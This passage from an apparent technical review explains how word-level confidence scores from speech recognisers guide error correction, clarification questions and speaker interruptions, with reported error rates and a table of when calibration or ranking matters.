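If the transcribed word has a calibrated score of 0.99, a corrector should replace it with "asked" only if "asked" is more than 99% likely, which the context can't justify. If the score is 0.40, "asked" only has to be more than 40% likely, so a good guess is enough. Without scores, the corrector has to estimate from the text alone how likely the transcribed word is to be correct, so an unusual word looks like an error even if the speaker said it clearly.

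The trained model behaved roughly as this rule suggests. On TORGO, it tried to change 31% of the sentences with below-average scores and 5% of the others. In both groups, it improved about twice as many sentences as it made worse. The scores therefore seem to have affected how often the model tried to correct sentences more than how well it corrected them.

Most of the benefit on TORGO came from preventing harmful changes, and the simple filters prevented nearly as many. The small remaining gain also depended on how the word scores were calculated. The researchers tried twelve methods and reported the best result, but five of the twelve left TORGO with more errors than no correction. With transcripts from Whisper, eleven of the twelve did, and the worst raised the WER from 8.6% to 15.4%. The model had learned from Parakeet's scores, and the same score from Whisper may indicate a different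 chance of error.

Scores also can't help with errors that the recogniser scored highly, because a corrector guided by scores leaves those words unchanged. Checking the corrected text against the audio could catch some of these errors. *Read What You Hear* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a speech synthesis model to calculate how likely the recorded sounds are for a given text. Choosing transcripts this way reduced errors by up to 20%, with the largest gains in noisy audio. The same calculation could compare "loss of hair" with "loss of hearing" before a program accepts the change. It would also provide new evidence for rewritten words, to which the original scores no longer apply.

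### Asking the speaker

Unlike other software, a spoken dialogue system can ask the speaker about a doubtful word. Peng and colleagues built one that tries to identify why a word is doubtful before choosing a question. If the audio is poor, it asks the speaker to repeat the words or move somewhere quieter. If the audio is clear but the word is unfamiliar, repetition won't help much, so it asks for an explanation or a spelling. A separate detector looks for missing words.

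In clear recordings of financial calls, the detector for unfamiliar words found 58% of the wrong words, while an entropy score with the same rate of false alarms found 24%. In accented speech, the detector found 39% and the entropy score found 13%. But the entropy score found more wrong words than the detector on one of the four sets of unfamiliar recordings.

The system then held up to three rounds of clarification:

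| Speech | WER before | WER after |
|---|---|---|
| Financial calls with added noise | 17.6% | 12.1% |
| Podcasts, audiobooks and online videos | 14.6% | 12.3% |
| English with an Indian accent | 6.1% | 4.7% |
| Newspaper text read aloud | 4.2% | 3.8% |

On the newspaper text, a language model that wrote a corrected version from the recogniser's best candidate transcripts did about as well as asking a person for clarification. Asking was clearly better for noisy and accented speech, where the text alone isn't enough to work out what was said.

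In place of real users, a language model that knew the intended meaning wrote the replies, and a synthetic voice spoke them. When that voice had the original speaker's accent, the improvement for Indian-accented speech shrank by about a third. The diagnosis of causes was sometimes wrong, but misdiagnosed sentences still got about 60% of the benefit. The biggest remaining problem was errors that none of the detectors flagged.

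Parashar and colleagues ask for a repetition while the speaker is still talking. Their system estimates how many errors a repetition would fix in each doubtful stretch, and it interrupts if

expected errors fixed > cost of interrupting + cost per word × words to repeat

It then asks what the speaker said between the two words on either side of that stretch.

In meetings recorded with distant microphones, this removed 23% of word errors when a synthetic voice gave the replies and 16% when the replies came from a close microphone. But the system was allowed roughly five interruptions a minute, which people in few meetings would tolerate. When allowed about two a minute, it only matched a language model that removed 6% of the errors without interrupting. The researchers warn that the system could interrupt people more often if the recogniser handles their accents poorly, but they have not measured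 this.

### Calibration, ranking or both

These uses make different demands on the scores:

| Use | Calibration | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating the total number of errors | needed | not needed |
| Sending the worst 10% of recordings to a person | not needed | needed, for whole recordings |
| Accepting transcripts up to a fixed error rate | needed | needed |
| Correcting only the text below a tuned threshold | not needed | needed |
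| Giving a language model the score of each word | needed | needed |
| Deciding whether to interrupt a speaker | needed | needed |

When a program accepts transcripts up to a fixed error rate, the number of good ones it can keep depends on how well the confidence scores rank them. Calibrated scores can be used to work out where to set the cutoff. The cutoff can also be chosen from a labelled sample without calibration, as long as the new speech resembles the sample.

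A trained corrector is a special case because it can learn, for example, that words a particular recogniser scores at 0.95 are correct only 80% of the time. The scores must keep the same meaning after training, so replacing the recogniser, or even the formula for its word scores, means testing the corrector again.
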